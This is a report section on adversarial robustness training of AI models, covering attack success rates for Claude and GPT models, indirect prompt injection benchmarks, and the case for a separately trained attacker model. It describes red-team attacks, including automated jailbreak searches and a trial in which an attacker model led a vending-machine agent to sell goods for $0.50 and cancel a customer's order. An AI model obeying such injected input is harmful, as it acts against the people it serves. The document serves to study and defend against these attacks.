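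### Claude under repeated attack

There is less evidence about Anthropic's training cycle. Wallace and colleagues cite its 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an example of reinforcement learning that rewards a model for resisting malicious inputs. This citation by a competitor does not show how often Anthropic updates its attacks, or whether it has since started training its own attacker.

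More is available on how Claude stands up to attackers who keep trying. Superalign reproduces these results from Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, which used an adaptive attack tool called Shade:

| Task | Extra safeguards | Attempts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding with a limited set of tools | Off | 200 | 0% |
| Coding with a limited set of tools | On | 200 | 0% |
| Operating a computer through its screen | Off | 1 | 17.8% |
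| Operating a computer through its screen | Off | 200 | 78.6% |
| Operating a computer through its screen | On | 200 | 57.1% |

The same model never failed in one setting but usually failed in the other, so a single robustness figure can be badly misleading. The safeguards helped with computer use, but attackers with 200 attempts still succeeded more than half the time.

In Anthropic's later browser tests of Claude Opus 5, attackers succeeded in fewer than one scenario in ten, even without the extra safeguards. These tests used a different type of agent and a different number of attempts from the earlier ones, so comparing the two sets of results does not measure progress between models.

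### Evidence from later models and outside tests

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. In its system card, OpenAI says that new training techniques made Astra significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer conversations. It tested Astra against its newest internal attackers and against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods, which can reveal defences that a model has forgotten. In a separate safety overview, OpenAI says that Astra responded more safely to harmful requests and made fewer unnecessary refusals.

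Indirect prompt injection remains a weak point. *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an article by the German IT company ctsd, reports second-hand that Astra resisted 99.99% of direct injections but failed in 8.5% of test scenarios with indirect ones, compared with 4.8% for Claude Opus 5. The 8.5% is a share of scenarios, whereas OpenAI's 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol is a share of attempts, so the two figures do not show that Astra is less robust than Sol.

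Robustness can also decline from one release to the next. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* in November 2026. In a passage quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from the newsletter thezvi, OpenAI says it adjusted the refusal boundaries for high-risk requests in both GPT-6.2 models after seeing jailbreak resistance get worse. Years of safety training on earlier models evidently did not guarantee that the new ones would be as robust. Adjusting a refusal boundary is a quick fix, but it may also block legitimate requests close to it.

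OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes a narrower test from the same month, in which automated attackers adapted their prompts to recover a model's hidden reasoning. They succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones. OpenAI's defences against this kind of theft include model training, classifiers and API restrictions. The test compared whole systems, so the share of the improvement due to adversarial training is unknown.

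Few outside tests cover the newest models. Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total*, a page that collects benchmark results, lists these attack success rates from May 2026:

| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 16.6% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 27.2% |
| GLM-5 | 27.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29.6% |

GPT-5.3-Codex comes from a generation of models probably trained on attacks from GPT-Red's precursors, yet it did little better on the benchmark than GLM-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Early versions of OpenAI's cycle may have protected mainly against attacks that the company's own red-teamers found. The benchmark does not include GPT-5.6, which was trained on attacks from a much stronger attacker, so it cannot show whether this problem remains.

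### Why separate phases remain attractive

The experiments on smaller models give some reason to train an attacker and a defender together, but a company may still want to keep its production model out of the joint training.

**A separate phase lets developers inspect attacks before they affect the production model.** Developers can remove attacks that win only through ambiguous instructions or grading mistakes. They can also measure each attack several times, as OpenAI did to separate weaker attacks from stronger ones. A run that uses each attack as soon as the attacker writes it leaves less time for either.

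**The attacker stays separate from the product.** OpenAI keeps GPT-Red separate from its deployed models so that outsiders cannot use GPT-Red's malicious skills. Joint training with two sets of weights, as in AdvGame, also produces a defender that has not learned to attack. Training in separate phases isolates the attacker further, because the production run receives only the attacker's prompts. A developer can therefore keep the attacker on a few closely guarded machines.

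**Failures do less damage when the attacker is trained separately.** Joint training can be sensitive to small choices, such as AdvGame's use of moving averages. In a production run, the model also learns to write code, use tools and follow instructions, so instability could waste far more than the safety training. If a separate attacker's training run fails, developers can discard the attacker and start again without changing the product.

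**One attacker can be reused for many models.** Training GPT-Red for a single model would be expensive, but OpenAI can use it to train and test several. It can also attack finished products. In one trial, GPT-Red attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising in a simulation, GPT-Red cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, got the agent to order an item worth over $100 and offer it, also for $0.50, and cancelled another customer's order.

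**Separate training phases make safety reviews easier.** OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release. A finished model with fixed test results is easier to review than one whose opponent and training prompts are still changing.

The main drawback is the time between one trained attacker and the next. Outsiders can study a released model for weeks while its weights stay the same, and they are not limited to GPT-Red's methods. OpenAI tries to cover this gap with further searches and safeguards it can change without retraining the model. Before the full release of GPT-5.6, OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU-hours, about 900 times the compute of the longest AdvGame run, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which work across many harmful requests. It said that automated red-teaming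 would continue during deployment. In its account of preparing Astra, OpenAI says it used jailbreaks from this kind of search to strengthen the system around GPT-5.6. That system also gained classifiers that check the model's internal activations for signs of cyber abuse.
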